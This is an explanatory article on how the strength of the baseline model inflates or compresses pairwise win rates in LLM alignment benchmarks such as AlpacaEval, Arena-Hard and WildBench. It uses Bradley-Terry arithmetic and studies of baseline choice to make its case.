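# How the choice of baseline inflates pairwise win rates in alignment evaluation

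## What a pairwise win rate measures

A pairwise win rate is the share of prompts on which a judge prefers one AI system's answer to another's. Researchers use it to evaluate alignment methods, the training procedures that turn a raw language model into an assistant whose answers people want. They usually compare every system under test with one fixed system, the *baseline*, and report each result as a single percentage, such as a 70% win rate. That percentage depends on the baseline as well as the method, so the same method scores higher against a weaker baseline.

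### Why evaluators compare answers in pairs

A language model first learns to continue text from the internet. This makes it fluent but not helpful, so developers train it further. In *supervised fine-tuning*, they train it to imitate good answers to example prompts. In *preference learning*, people or other models mark the better of two answers to a prompt, and training makes answers of the preferred kind more likely. The best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), first fits a reward model that predicts these choices, then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the marked pairs. Liu, Yu and colleagues note in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) that RLHF and its variant with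 AI feedback remain the predominant approach where nobody can check an answer mechanically.

Tasks of that sort are also hard to grade because, unlike a sum, they have no single right answer. There are countless good ways to explain a tax form to a teenager, for example. Older metrics scored an answer by its resemblance to a stored model answer, but Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* that it is difficult to collect stored answers varied enough to cover every good answer. Some benchmarks instead have a judge mark each answer out of ten. Choosing between two answers is easier because the judge needs no absolute scale, and it produces the same kind of data that preference learning trains on.

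### From one verdict to a percentage

The evaluator takes a prompt from a fixed set and collects the tested system's answer. Next to it goes the *reference output*, here the baseline's answer to the same prompt, which benchmarks usually store in advance. The *judge*, a person or a language model, reads the prompt and both answers and returns a verdict. The evaluator converts the verdict into a number, does the same for every other prompt, and averages. For a tested system $m$, a baseline $b$ and $N$ prompts,

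$$\text{win rate}(m,b) = \frac{100\%}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i ,$$

where $v_i$ is 1 if the judge prefers the tested answer on prompt $i$, 0 if it prefers the reference output, and 0.5 for a tie.

Dubois and colleagues list the properties that make a pairwise win rate easy to interpret. It runs from 0% to 100%, and swapping the two systems turns 70% into 30%. A system compared with itself scores exactly 50%, so 50% means parity with the baseline, whichever baseline is used.

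Many judges choose among five verdicts instead of three: much better, slightly better, tie, slightly worse, much worse. A plain win rate ignores the degree. Other scores keep it, and they do so differently. WildBench, a benchmark of real users' requests by Lin, Deng and colleagues (2024), awards +1, +0.5, 0, −0.5 and −1. Arena-Hard draws its prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models. Its scoring rule, as Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, describes it, counts a strong preference as three wins, a slight one as one win and a tie as half. Suppose a judge has compared ten answers with their reference outputs:

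| Verdict on the tested answer | Prompts | Plain win rate | WildBench reward | Arena-Hard weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Much better | 1 | 1 | +1 | 3 wins |
| Slightly better | 4 | 1 each | +0.5 each | 1 win each |
| Tie | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | half a win |
| Slightly worse | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 1 loss |
| Much worse | 3 | 0 | −1 each | 3 losses each |
| **Result** | 10 | 5.5/10 = 55% | −0.5/10 = −0.05 | 7.5/18 ≈ 42% |

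The tested system wins more often than it loses, but most of its losses are heavy. It ranks ahead of the baseline on plain win rate and behind it on both graded scores. The scores differ because a plain win rate records only how often the judge prefers the tested answer, not by how much. A method that slightly improves most answers and badly damages a few can therefore still score as an improvement. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, designed Arena-Hard's graded scoring to penalise large losses more heavily.

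AlpacaEval is the third widely used benchmark of this type. According to its documentation, version 2.0 instead uses the probabilities that the judge model assigns to its possible verdicts. If the judge assigns a probability of 60 percent to the tested answer and 40 percent to the baseline, the comparison contributes 0.6, whereas a plain count would contribute 1.

The half point for a tie can affect a win rate because ties are common and their number depends on how the evaluator instructs the judge. Yorke held fixed the answers of two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini, to 500 Arena-Hard prompts and varied only the instructions to the judge, GPT-4.1. The share of prompts that ended in a tie was 18.5% with the standard instructions, which have the judge reason first, and 43.5% with shorter instructions that asked only for a verdict. Only 4% of prompts switched from one winner to the other,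 yet GPT-4.1 mini's score fell by 4.1 points with the shorter instructions, from slightly above 50% to slightly below it.

### How far to trust the judge

Language models took over most judging because they are cheap and agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023) reported that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences over 80% of the time, about as often as two humans agreed with each other. On another set of questions, *AlpacaEval* reported that its GPT-4 judge matched the majority of human annotators 69% of the time, while a single human annotator matched the majority of the others 66% of the time and cost more than twenty times as much. People often disagree about which answer to an everyday prompt is better, as the *AlpacaEval* figures show, and this limits how certain any judge's verdict can be.

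Many judges also favour an answer because of where it appears, which is known as position bias. AlpacaEval randomises the order of the two answers, and Arena-Hard has the judge compare each pair twice, once in each order. Bias towards a family of models is harder to cancel. *RLBFF*, a 2025 paper on training with human feedback, cites results in which GPT-4.1, as Arena-Hard judge, gave the top seven places to OpenAI models. *RLBFF* also notes that GPT-4.1 rated Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro only slightly above GPT-4.1 mini, although human voters on Chatbot Arena ranked the two 1st and 34th.

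A win rate is much better evidence about a system than a single verdict is about an answer. When Yorke reran an identical set-up, the verdict changed between win, tie and loss on 21% of prompts, but the overall score moved by about one point because similar numbers of changes went in each direction and mostly cancelled out.

### Whom to compare with

Evaluators have used very different things as the other half of the pair:

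- **The untuned starting model.** The win rate then measures what training changed. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, evaluated methods this way. On one dataset their RLHF models beat the starting model on between 55% and 70% of prompts, depending on how tightly the training held the model to its starting point.
- **An answer from a dataset**, such as the one that human annotators preferred when the dataset was made. Here the opponent is a collection of texts, perhaps from many writers, and no single system stands behind it.
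- **An older chatbot.** The first AlpacaEval used OpenAI's text-davinci-003.
- **A strong current model**, so that the win rate shows how close a method comes to the state of the art. Strong baselines age into the previous category quickly.
- **The system's own uncorrected output.** For a method that revises drafts, the draft is the natural opponent, and the win rate isolates the effect of the revision.

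Each of these answers a different question, and a 70% in one row has no fixed relation to a 70% in another.

The alternative is to compare every system with every other, without a baseline. This takes $M(M-1)/2$ pairs for $M$ systems, so 10 systems make 45 pairs and 100 systems make 4,950. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) ran the full set for 22 models on 750 prompts, which took 173,250 comparisons for each judge. With a single baseline, which they call the anchor, they needed 16,500. The gap widens as a leaderboard grows, since a 23rd model would need 750 more comparisons with a single baseline and 16,500 without one. A fixed baseline also lets separate laboratories add results to the same table without access to each other's models, provided they all use the same baseline.

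### The baselines behind three benchmarks

The current versions of the three benchmarks differ on almost every choice described so far. The entries in the first row come from *AlpacaEval* and Dubois and colleagues, those in the second from Yorke, Liu and colleagues and Don-Yehiya and colleagues, and those in the third from the documentation of *WildBench*, which the research institute Ai2 maintains.

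| Benchmark | Prompts | Baseline | Default judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 805 general instructions | GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 preview | GPT-4 Turbo |
| Arena-Hard v2.0 | 500 hard prompts, mainly coding and mathematics | o3-mini | Gemini 2.5 (official) or GPT-4.1 |
| Arena-Hard v2.0, creative writing | 250 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | as above |
| WildBench v2 | 1,024 real user requests | GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 2 70B Chat, averaged | GPT-4 Turbo |

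Unlike the other benchmarks, WildBench uses three baselines at different levels of ability, because Lin and colleagues considered a single baseline noisy and biased. They also count a slight win as a tie when the winning answer is much longer, to guard against judges' preference for longer answers.

Arena-Hard has changed its baseline once, from a March 2023 version of GPT-4, while AlpacaEval 2.0 still compares new systems with a model from 2023. The name of a benchmark doesn't settle which baseline a paper used. *S-SPPO* (2026) reports AlpacaEval 2.0 results against the default, GPT-4 Turbo, *Alignment through Meta-Weighted Online Sampling* (2025) reports them against GPT-4o, and *InSPO* (2025) names text-davinci-003, the baseline of the first version of AlpacaEval. A score of "60% on AlpacaEval 2" would therefore mean something different in each of these papers. The old and new versions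 of Arena-Hard also overlap in use, and *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) still measured against the 2023 GPT-4.

Some researchers have noticed that the default baselines are becoming less informative. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) ran WildBench against GPT-4 responses and again against Gemini 2.5 Flash. The stated reason was that, beyond a certain point, a larger margin over GPT-4 Turbo may track real improvement less closely.

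### The case for win rates

Win rates are cheap to obtain and have reproduced human rankings well. An AlpacaEval run costs less than $10 and takes a few minutes. Dubois and colleagues report that, after a correction for answer length, AlpacaEval's ranking of 38 models had a correlation of 0.98 with Chatbot Arena's. Lin and colleagues give the same figure for WildBench among top-ranking models, though Ai2 lists only six models in that group, which is few for a correlation. Both results concern models from 2024 and earlier. They show agreement about the order of the models, which a benchmark can get right even when the sizes of the gaps between them depend heavily on the baseline.

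Zhang and Ranganath argue from first principles, starting with what preference data contains: prompts, pairs of answers from two sources, and a label for the preferred answer in each pair. They set two conditions that a way of scoring a model must meet to respect that data. First, when there is only one prompt, one possible answer from the model and one from the baseline, the score must rise whenever the probability that the judge prefers the model's answer rises. Second, if a model gives one sort of answer 30% of the time and another sort 70% of the time, its score must be a 30:70 mixture of the scores for each sort. The same applies to mixtures of prompts and mixtures of baselines.

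Together these conditions leave very little room. The first fixes the score for single answers, and the second extends it to everything else, because any model's behaviour is a mixture of single answers. The score has to be

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y}\,\mathbb{E}_{y_0}\big[\,h\big(p(y \text{ preferred to } y_0 \mid x)\big)\big],$$

an average over prompts $x$, the model's answers $y$ and the baseline's answers $y_0$, where $h$ is some strictly increasing function. If $h$ changes nothing, this is the ordinary win rate.

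The result rules out some popular substitutes, including ranking accuracy, the share of stored answer pairs in which the model gives the better answer the higher probability. Ranking accuracy fails the second condition because the model may rarely write either answer. DPO's training loss fails too. Zhang and Ranganath show that it can improve while the win rate gets worse, so they advise developers to choose among saved versions of a model by win rate.

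They also derive the highest win rate over the starting model that one round of supervised fine-tuning can reach when it trains on the preferred answer from each pair of the model's own samples. This limit is 50% plus twice the variance, across the model's answers, in how often each would be preferred to another of its answers. If the judge ranks a wide range of answers consistently and never calls a tie, the variance is 1/12 and the limit is two thirds, or about 67%.

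The theorem covers only preference data, so it gives no reason to ignore other evidence, such as whether an answer is true or dangerous. The *AlpacaEval* documentation warns that the benchmark's score does not measure the risks a model could cause. The theorem also leaves the function $h$ unspecified, so the proof does not determine how much more a large preference should count than a small one.

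Zhang and Ranganath's theorem does not determine which baseline to use; it holds for any baseline the user specifies. They do identify a case in which the choice doesn't affect which model is best. If every answer has a fixed strength and the chance of winning depends only on the difference in strength, as in the Bradley-Terry model, then the model that does best against one baseline does best against all of them. But this describes the ideal end point of training. Real methods stop short of it, and their win rates still depend on the baseline. The assumption is also demanding. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, A must beat C almost exactly 78% of the time. Without this assumption, the best model generally depends on the baseline.

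## How baseline strength sets the win rate

The Bradley-Terry model, when applied to whole systems, gives each system a single strength. This is too simple to be exact, but the model still shows how much of a win rate comes from the method and how much from the baseline.

### The logistic curve

If the method has strength $s_{\text{method}}$ and the baseline has strength $s_{\text{baseline}}$, then

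$$P(\text{method wins}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_{\text{method}}-s_{\text{baseline}})}}.$$

Don-Yehiya and colleagues use an equivalent formula to rank models, and so does Chatbot Arena, as Xu, Gaur and colleagues explain in *The Progress Illusion* (2025). The chance of winning follows an S-shaped logistic curve when plotted against the difference in strength. Two equally strong systems each win 50% of the time. A lead of 1 gives a win rate of 73%, a lead of 2 gives 88%, 3 gives 95% and 4 gives 98%. The curve is steep in the middle and almost flat at both ends, so the same extra strength adds fewer percentage points as a method's lead over its baseline grows.

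The formula uses only the difference between the strengths, so lowering the baseline's strength by 1 has the same effect on the win rate as raising the method's strength by 1. Someone who sees only the win rate can't tell which happened. A weaker baseline also raises every method's win rate, even though no method has improved.

The arithmetic is easier with odds, the number of wins per loss. A win rate of 80% means odds of 4, and a win rate of 50% means odds of 1. In the Bradley-Terry model, odds multiply along a chain:

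$$\text{odds}(A \text{ over } C) = \text{odds}(A \text{ over } B)\times\text{odds}(B \text{ over } C).$$

Changing the baseline therefore multiplies every method's odds of winning by the same factor, which is the odds that the old baseline beats the new one. If the old baseline beats the new one 80% of the time, every method's odds should become four times as high. This prediction can be checked against real benchmarks.

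### One small advance, three baselines

Suppose that B is an established alignment method and A is a new one. In a head-to-head comparison, A beats B on 55% of prompts and loses on 45%. The odds are 55/45, or about 1.22, which corresponds to a lead in strength of 0.20. This is a modest advance. Now suppose that three laboratories test both methods, each with a different baseline:

| Baseline | B's win rate | A's win rate | Gap in points | Relative rise in wins | Relative fall in losses |
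|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Much weaker than B | 90% | 91.7% | 1.7 | 2% | 17% |
| As strong as B | 50% | 55% | 5 | 10% | 10% |
| Much stronger than B | 10% | 12.0% | 2.0 | 20% | 2% |

In the first row, B's odds against the weak baseline are 90/10 = 9. Multiplying by 55/45 gives A's odds of 11, or 11 wins in 12 comparisons (91.7%). In the last row, B's odds are 1/9, A's are about 0.136, and A's win rate is 12.0%.

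A wins 92% of comparisons against the weak baseline, but B already won 90%. In units of strength, A leads this baseline by 2.40 and B leads it by 2.20, so more than nine tenths of A's lead existed before anyone developed A. The 92% correctly measures A against the baseline, but it is almost no evidence of how much A improves on existing methods. Readers may therefore mistake it for a large advance.

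A strong baseline makes it tempting to report the relative gain. A rise from 10% to 12% is a "20% relative improvement", but the same two methods would show a relative gain of only 10% against an even baseline and 2% against a weak one. The relative gain is largest against a strong baseline because a method that loses nearly every comparison has a win rate almost equal to its odds of winning. Multiplying those odds by 1.22 therefore raises its win rate by nearly 22%.

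Researchers with a weak baseline can get an equally impressive figure by reporting the relative reduction in losses. A loses 8.3% of its comparisons with the baseline and B loses 10%, so A's loss rate is 17% lower. All of these percentages describe the same 55-to-45 advantage of A over B. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, the ratio of A's odds of beating the baseline to B's is 1.22 in every row.

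The gap in percentage points between two methods also changes with the baseline. Near a win rate of $p$ (written as a fraction), a small lead in strength of $d$ adds about $d \times p(1-p)$ to the win rate. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 at a win rate of 50% and 0.09 at 10% or 90%, so the gap between two similar methods shrinks by nearly two thirds when a change of baseline moves their win rates from about 50% to about 10% or 90%, and it approaches zero as the win rates near 0% or 100%.

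### AlpacaEval's change of baseline

On 3 January 2024 the maintainers of AlpacaEval replaced their baseline, text-davinci-003, with the much stronger GPT-4 Turbo. According to the *AlpacaEval* documentation, they wanted a more challenging benchmark that better reflected the state of the art. Scores fell sharply:

| Model | Version 1, against text-davinci-003 | Version 2.0, against GPT-4 Turbo | Factor by which the odds fell |
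|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 95.3% | 23.6% | 66 |
| Vicuna-13B | 70.4% | 5.8% | 38 |
| Alpaca-7B | 26.5% | 2.6% | 14 |

The first column of scores comes from the documentation. In the second column, the figures for GPT-4 and Alpaca come from Dubois and colleagues, and the figure for Vicuna (5.83% before rounding) comes from Xu and colleagues. Vicuna and Alpaca are early open chatbots. The leaderboard lists the March 2023 version of GPT-4 separately, with a score of 22.1%.

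AlpacaEval 2.0 publishes two win rates for each model, one raw and one corrected for answer length. The raw rate is the right one to compare with version 1, whose win rates had no length correction. Xu and colleagues label their column just "Winrate", but its values match the raw rates. They give 22.07% for the March 2023 GPT-4, for which Dubois and colleagues list 22.1% raw and 35.3% corrected. For Vicuna, a July 2024 copy of the leaderboard in Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?* lists 5.8% raw and 9.2% corrected.

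The new baseline changed the gaps between the models' scores as well as the scores themselves. In version 1, Vicuna was 25 points below GPT-4 and 44 points above Alpaca, so it appeared closer to GPT-4. In version 2.0, it was 18 points below GPT-4 and only 3 above Alpaca. Measured by the odds of winning, Vicuna is closer to Alpaca than to GPT-4 in both versions. GPT-4's odds were 8.5 times Vicuna's in version 1 and 5.0 times in version 2.0, while Vicuna's odds were 6.6 times Alpaca's in version 1 and 2.3 times in version 2.0.

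The maintainers changed more than the baseline. They also replaced the judge, GPT-4, with GPT-4 Turbo, rewrote the judge's instructions so that it answered with a single token (a word or part of a word), and began to count its probabilities instead of whole wins. To their surprise, the last two changes also weakened the judge's preference for long answers.

If the maintainers had changed only the baseline, and if the Bradley-Terry model held exactly, the odds of all three models would have fallen by the same factor. In fact the factor for GPT-4 is nearly five times the factor for Alpaca. Two of the other changes may help to explain this:

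- **Counting probabilities** probably helped Alpaca. A judge that is almost sure the baseline's answer is better may still give the other answer a probability of 1% or 2%, so a model that loses nearly every comparison still collects a small score.
- **Changing the judge** probably hurt GPT-4, given judges' bias towards their own family of models. In version 1, GPT-4 judged its own answers against those of an older model. In version 2.0 the judge, GPT-4 Turbo, is also the baseline, so a preference for its own answers would lower every other model's score.

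Dubois and colleagues kept GPT-4 Turbo as the baseline and used three different models as judges. Mistral Large had a length-corrected win rate of 32.7% with GPT-4 Turbo as judge, 28.2% with Claude 3 Opus and 45.5% when it judged its own answers. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 30.2%, 20.5% and 34.3% with the same three judges. Among the models they tested, the choice of judge changed the odds of winning by a factor of about 2 at most.

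The three models in the table saw their odds of winning fall by factors of 14 to 66, so a change of judge on that scale would explain only a small part of the drop. Most of Vicuna's fall from 70% to 6% therefore reflects a stronger opponent. The experiment did not include version 1's judge with its original instructions, so the effects of the judge and the opponent can't be separated exactly. The factor of 38 may therefore partly reflect the change of judge, and not only how much stronger GPT-4 Turbo is than text-davinci-003.

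### WildBench's three baselines

WildBench gives cleaner evidence because its prompts and judge stay the same and only the baseline changes. Xu and colleagues list the separate scores of 21 models, including these four:

| Tested model | Against GPT-4 Turbo | Against Claude 3 Haiku | Against Llama 2 70B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +1.66 | +43.26 | +52.54 | +32.49 |
| Qwen2 72B | −34.08 | +13.04 | +31.84 | +3.60 |
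| Mixtral 8x7B | −50.15 | −11.62 | +9.67 | −17.37 |
| Gemma 2B | −86.08 | −69.63 | −58.84 | −71.52 |

Each of these scores is the average WildBench reward (half a point for a slight win) multiplied by 100, not a win rate. The scale runs from −100, when the tested answer is much worse on every prompt, to +100, and 0 means parity. Different sets of verdicts can produce the same score. For example, Mixtral would get about −50 if its answers were slightly worse than GPT-4 Turbo's on every prompt, and also if they were much worse on half the prompts and tied on the rest.

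Mixtral loses heavily, loses narrowly or wins narrowly, depending on the baseline. Adding 100 to each score and halving the result puts the three scores on the 0 to 100 range of a win rate, at 24.9, 44.2 and 54.8. These are not ordinary win rates, because a slight win counts as three quarters of a win, but they show that switching between two reasonable baselines moves Mixtral by about 30 points.

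The table shows the shape of the logistic curve. When the baseline changes from GPT-4 Turbo to Llama 2 70B, Qwen2 gains 66 points of reward, Mixtral 60, GPT-4o 51 and Gemma only 27. Qwen2 gains most because it crosses the steep middle of the curve, from well below parity to well above it. Gemma stays on the flat part at the bottom, where a much weaker baseline makes less difference.

The converted scores also allow a rough test of the prediction that a new baseline multiplies every model's odds by the same factor. Changing the baseline from GPT-4 Turbo to Llama 2 70B multiplies each of the 21 models' odds by between 2.9 and 4.3. This range is narrow for models as different as GPT-4o and Gemma 2B, and much narrower than the range in AlpacaEval, where the judge changed too.

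The factor is also about the right size. It should equal the odds that GPT-4 Turbo beats Llama 2 70B, and Lin and colleagues report a score of +58.4 for that pair, which converts to odds of 3.8. Their scores for the other pairs of baselines also fit the curve. GPT-4 Turbo scores +45.3 against Claude 3 Haiku, and Haiku scores +21.4 against Llama 2 70B. Multiplying the odds for those two pairs predicts a score of about +61 for GPT-4 Turbo against Llama 2 70B, close to the measured +58.4. These scores omit WildBench's length correction, so they differ slightly from those in the table. Without the correction, for example, Mixtral scores −13.5 against Haiku and +10.4 against Llama 2 70B.

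Lin and colleagues use the baselines to sort models by strength into those that beat Haiku, those that beat Llama 2 70B but not Haiku, and those that beat neither. Mixtral is in the middle group. This placement is more informative than Mixtral's average of −17.37, which would change if WildBench replaced any one of its baselines.

Their results also include a version of Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, that other researchers had trained with SimPO, an alignment method that uses preference learning. This version scores +45.7 against Llama 2 70B. Quoted alone, that figure would overstate SimPO's contribution, since the starting model already scored +15.7 against the same baseline. Against GPT-4 Turbo, the SimPO version scores −22.5, which looks like a failure. The gain over the starting model is a better guide to SimPO's contribution than either score. That gain was 30 points against Llama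 2 70B and 29 against Haiku, and the two are similar because both fall near the middle of the curve.

### Where one number per model fails

The Bradley-Terry model fits WildBench's baselines fairly well, but it has two weaknesses when researchers apply it to a whole benchmark.

A benchmark's win rate is an average over prompts, and an average of logistic curves is not a logistic curve. Suppose method B beats the baseline 50% of the time on half the prompts and 99% of the time on the other half, so its overall win rate is 74.5%. If method A has a 55-to-45 advantage over B on every prompt, it beats the baseline 55% of the time on the first half and 99.2% on the second, or 77.1% overall. Applying the logistic curve directly to B's overall win rate would predict 78.1%. A's actual gain over B is 2.6 points instead of 3.6, because A has almost no room to improve on the prompts where B already wins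 99% of the time.

The other, more serious weakness is that the difference in strength between two systems can vary from prompt to prompt. If a model writes better poems than its baseline but worse code, its overall "strength" depends on how many of the prompts ask for code. That share varies widely between benchmarks. By Lin and colleagues' count, coding makes up 6% of AlpacaEval's prompts, while coding and debugging make up more than 57% of Arena-Hard's.

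On AlpacaEval 2.0, the SimPO version of Llama 3 8B has a length-controlled win rate of 44.7%, compared with 34.4% for Llama 3 70B. On WildBench, the larger model is ahead. The small model does about as well as the large one on creative writing and requests for information, but worse overall. Lin and colleagues conclude that AlpacaEval underestimates the large model because of its selection of tasks and weaknesses in its instructions to the judge.

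Even with WildBench's prompts held fixed, the gap between these two models varies with the baseline in a way that a single strength score for each model can't explain. Llama 3 70B's lead is 3.5 points when the baseline is GPT-4 Turbo, 13 when it is Haiku and 4.5 when it is Llama 2 70B. The curve allows a somewhat larger gap in its middle, but not this much larger. Noise in the judge's verdicts may account for part of the difference.

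If a single number for each model's strength determined its win rates, every baseline would rank the models in the same order. The scores that Xu and colleagues list contradict this. Gemini 1.5 Flash scores 7 points higher than Llama 3 70B when the baseline is GPT-4 Turbo, but 6 points lower when the baseline is Llama 2 70B.

Dubois and colleagues allow for differences between prompts by adding a term to the curve. Leaving out the part that deals with length, their formula for the chance that model $m$ beats baseline $b$ on prompt $x$ is

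$$P(m \text{ beats } b \text{ on } x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-[(\theta_m-\theta_b)+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\gamma_x]}}.$$

Here $\theta$ is a model's general strength, $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of the prompt, and $\psi$ describes how the model's performance changes with difficulty. Because each model now has two parameters, $\theta$ and $\psi$, instead of one, two models with the same $\theta$ can rank differently on easy and hard prompts. The overall win rate is the average over the prompts.

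Once the formula has been fitted to AlpacaEval's verdicts, another model's $\theta$ and $\psi$ can replace the baseline's to predict the whole leaderboard with that model as the baseline. The judge doesn't have to compare any new pairs of answers. But the prediction is an extrapolation, because every verdict used to fit the formula came from a comparison with GPT-4 Turbo. A single scale of difficulty also can't represent a model that is good at hard coding problems and bad at hard poems.

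## Ceiling and floor effects

A ceiling effect occurs when nearly every method beats the baseline and their win rates crowd together just below 100%. If the baseline instead beats nearly every method, the win rates crowd together just above 0%, which is a floor effect. Both effects come from the flat ends of the logistic curve, and both make it harder to tell which of two methods is better.

### Why differences shrink near 0% and 100%

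A small gain in strength moves a win rate of $p$ by an amount proportional to $p(1-p)$, because that product is the slope of the logistic curve. For a method whose lead in strength over the baseline is $s$,

$$\frac{dp}{ds} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}\times\frac{e^{-s}}{1+e^{-s}} = p(1-p).$$

The first fraction is the chance of winning and the second is the chance of losing, so when either is close to zero, the slope is too. A method can raise its win rate only by turning losses into wins, and one that already wins 98% of the time has few losses left.

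Random error also shrinks near the ends of the scale, so extreme scores can look more precise than they are. Liu and colleagues list Arena-Hard v2.0 scores on the hard prompts, where the baseline, o3-mini, scores 50. OpenAI's o3 scores 86.8 with an uncertainty interval 2.2 points wide, GPT-4.1 mini scores 51.3 with an interval of 4.5 points, and the open model Athene-V2-Chat scores 14.3 with one of 2.4 points. Dividing half of each interval by $p(1-p)$ converts it to units of strength, giving about ±0.10, ±0.09 and ±0.10. The benchmark measures o3's strength no more precisely than GPT-4.1 mini's, despite the narrower interval.

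If methods A and B both beat the baseline on a prompt, or both lose to it, that prompt adds the same amount to both win rates and leaves the difference between them unchanged. A's answer may be far better than B's, but the win rates don't capture this because the judge compares each answer only with the baseline's. Deleting a prompt on which every method gets the same verdict would not change the ranking.

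Only a prompt on which A and B get different verdicts helps to order them. Such a prompt is an *informative comparison*. Suppose again that A has a 55-to-45 advantage over B, and that each method has the same chance of beating the baseline on every prompt, independently of the other. A alone wins with probability $p_A(1-p_B)$, and B alone wins with probability $p_B(1-p_A)$. The ratio of these two numbers is the ratio of the methods' odds, which is 55/45 for any baseline. The baseline therefore doesn't change how strongly the informative comparisons favour A, but it does change how many of them there are:

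| B's win rate | A's win rate | Share of prompts that are informative | Prompts that yield 617 informative comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 50% | 1,234 |
| 75% | 78.6% | 36% | about 1,730 |
| 90% | 91.7% | 17% | about 3,700 |
| 95% | 95.9% | 9% | about 7,100 |
| 99% | 99.2% | 2% | about 34,000 |

A standard statistical test needs about 617 informative comparisons to detect an advantage of this size. The numbers are similar at the bottom of the scale. Real benchmarks mix easy wins with hopeless prompts, which lowers the informative share further.

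### Twenty-two baselines on the same prompts

Don-Yehiya and colleagues measured how much this matters in practice by using each of 22 models as the baseline for the others on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard v2.0. Five open-weight models served as judges: DeepSeek-V3, two sizes of OpenAI's GPT-OSS and two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3. Each judge compared every pair of models on every prompt, for a total of 866,250 judgments.

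They then compared the ranking that each baseline produced with the same judge's all-pairs ranking, which depends on no single baseline, and with the human ranking on Chatbot Arena in September 2025. They measured agreement with *Kendall's tau*, the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A tau of 1 means identical rankings, and 0 means no relation.

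These are the results for some of the baselines with DeepSeek-V3 as judge:

| Baseline | Tau with all-pairs ranking | Tau with human ranking | Informative comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | .957 | .514 | 57.8% |
| o3-mini | .948 | .486 | 61.1% |
| Qwen3 32B | .905 | .581 | 59.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | .870 | .381 | 53.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | .827 | .448 | 50.9% |
| o3 | .818 | .324 | 45.5% |
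| Average of all 22 | .901 | .480 | 57.1% |

The 22 models form 231 pairs. With Gemma as the baseline, 5 pairs were ordered differently than in the all-pairs ranking, and with o3, 21 were. Don-Yehiya and colleagues plotted tau against each baseline's own rank and got an inverted U, with the highest tau for baselines in the middle of the ranking and the lowest for those at the top and bottom.

The evidence is more consistent for strong baselines than for weak ones. The strongest model, o3, was the worst baseline for all five judges on both measures. At the weak end, Llama 4 Maverick has a tau of only .827 in the table but reached .922 with the larger GPT-OSS model as judge. The judges also rank the models differently, so a model near the bottom for one judge may be higher for another.

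A replication on AlpacaEval's prompts, using 11 models of widely varying ability, shows the danger of a weak baseline more clearly. Falcon 40B, an open model from 2023, was the worst baseline, with a tau of .600. Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2 72B tied for the best, at .964. A preview version of GPT-4 Turbo, the model family that supplies AlpacaEval 2.0's default baseline, had a tau of .782.

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found earlier evidence of the problem with strong baselines. In *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, they tried each of 18 models as the baseline. With most of the strong judges, stronger baselines produced rankings that agreed less with Chatbot Arena's. But a single baseline can do nearly as well as comparing all pairs of models. With GPT-4 Turbo judging Arena-Hard's prompts, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 as baseline gave a rank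 correlation of .93 with Chatbot Arena, against .94 for all pairs.

The all-pairs ranking is an imperfect standard. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, it had a tau of only .495 with the human ranking, while the ranking from a single baseline, Qwen3 32B, had a tau of .581. High agreement with the all-pairs ranking shows that a baseline loses little of the judge's information, but such a baseline also reproduces the judge's mistakes.

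### Counting informative comparisons

The distribution of wins explains much of o3's poor performance as a baseline. On about 500 of the 750 prompts, no other model beat it. Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that an evaluator who uses o3 as the baseline wastes two thirds of the budget. At the other extreme, most models beat Llama 4 Maverick on many prompts. The number of models that beat Gemma varies much more evenly from prompt to prompt.

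They summarise this in a single number, the baseline's informativeness. For $M$ models and $N$ prompts, it is

$$I(b) = \frac{1}{N\binom{M}{2}}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\sum_{a<c}\mathbf{1}\big[v_{i,a}\neq v_{i,c}\big],$$

where $v_{i,a}$ is the verdict on model $a$ against baseline $b$ on prompt $i$, and $\mathbf{1}[\ldots]$ is 1 if the two verdicts differ and 0 if they match. In words, it is the average share of model pairs that a prompt separates. It ranged from 45% for o3 to 61% for o3-mini. Arena-Hard v2.0 uses o3-mini as its baseline for hard prompts, so by this measure its maintainers chose well for the models of the time.

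The figure is as high as 45%, even though no model beat o3 on two thirds of the prompts, because the formula uses all five verdicts. A prompt counts as informative if one model loses slightly to o3 and another loses heavily, or if one ties with o3 and another loses. A plain win rate doesn't distinguish a slight loss from a heavy one, so fewer than 45% of comparisons help to rank models by win rate when o3 is the baseline.

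If the judge could return only wins and losses, even the best baseline would leave about half of the comparisons between models uninformative. When a fraction $q$ of the tested models beat the baseline on a prompt, the prompt distinguishes only the pairs with one winner and one loser, about $2q(1-q)$ of all pairs. This share peaks at 50%, when half of the models win. Head-to-head comparison has no such limit, because every verdict is direct evidence about which of the two models is better.

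Across the 22 baselines, informativeness accounted for 59% of the variation in tau with the all-pairs ranking. All five baselines with informativeness below 54% had a tau of .870 or less, but high informativeness did not guarantee a high tau, which ranged from .844 to .957 among baselines above 57%.

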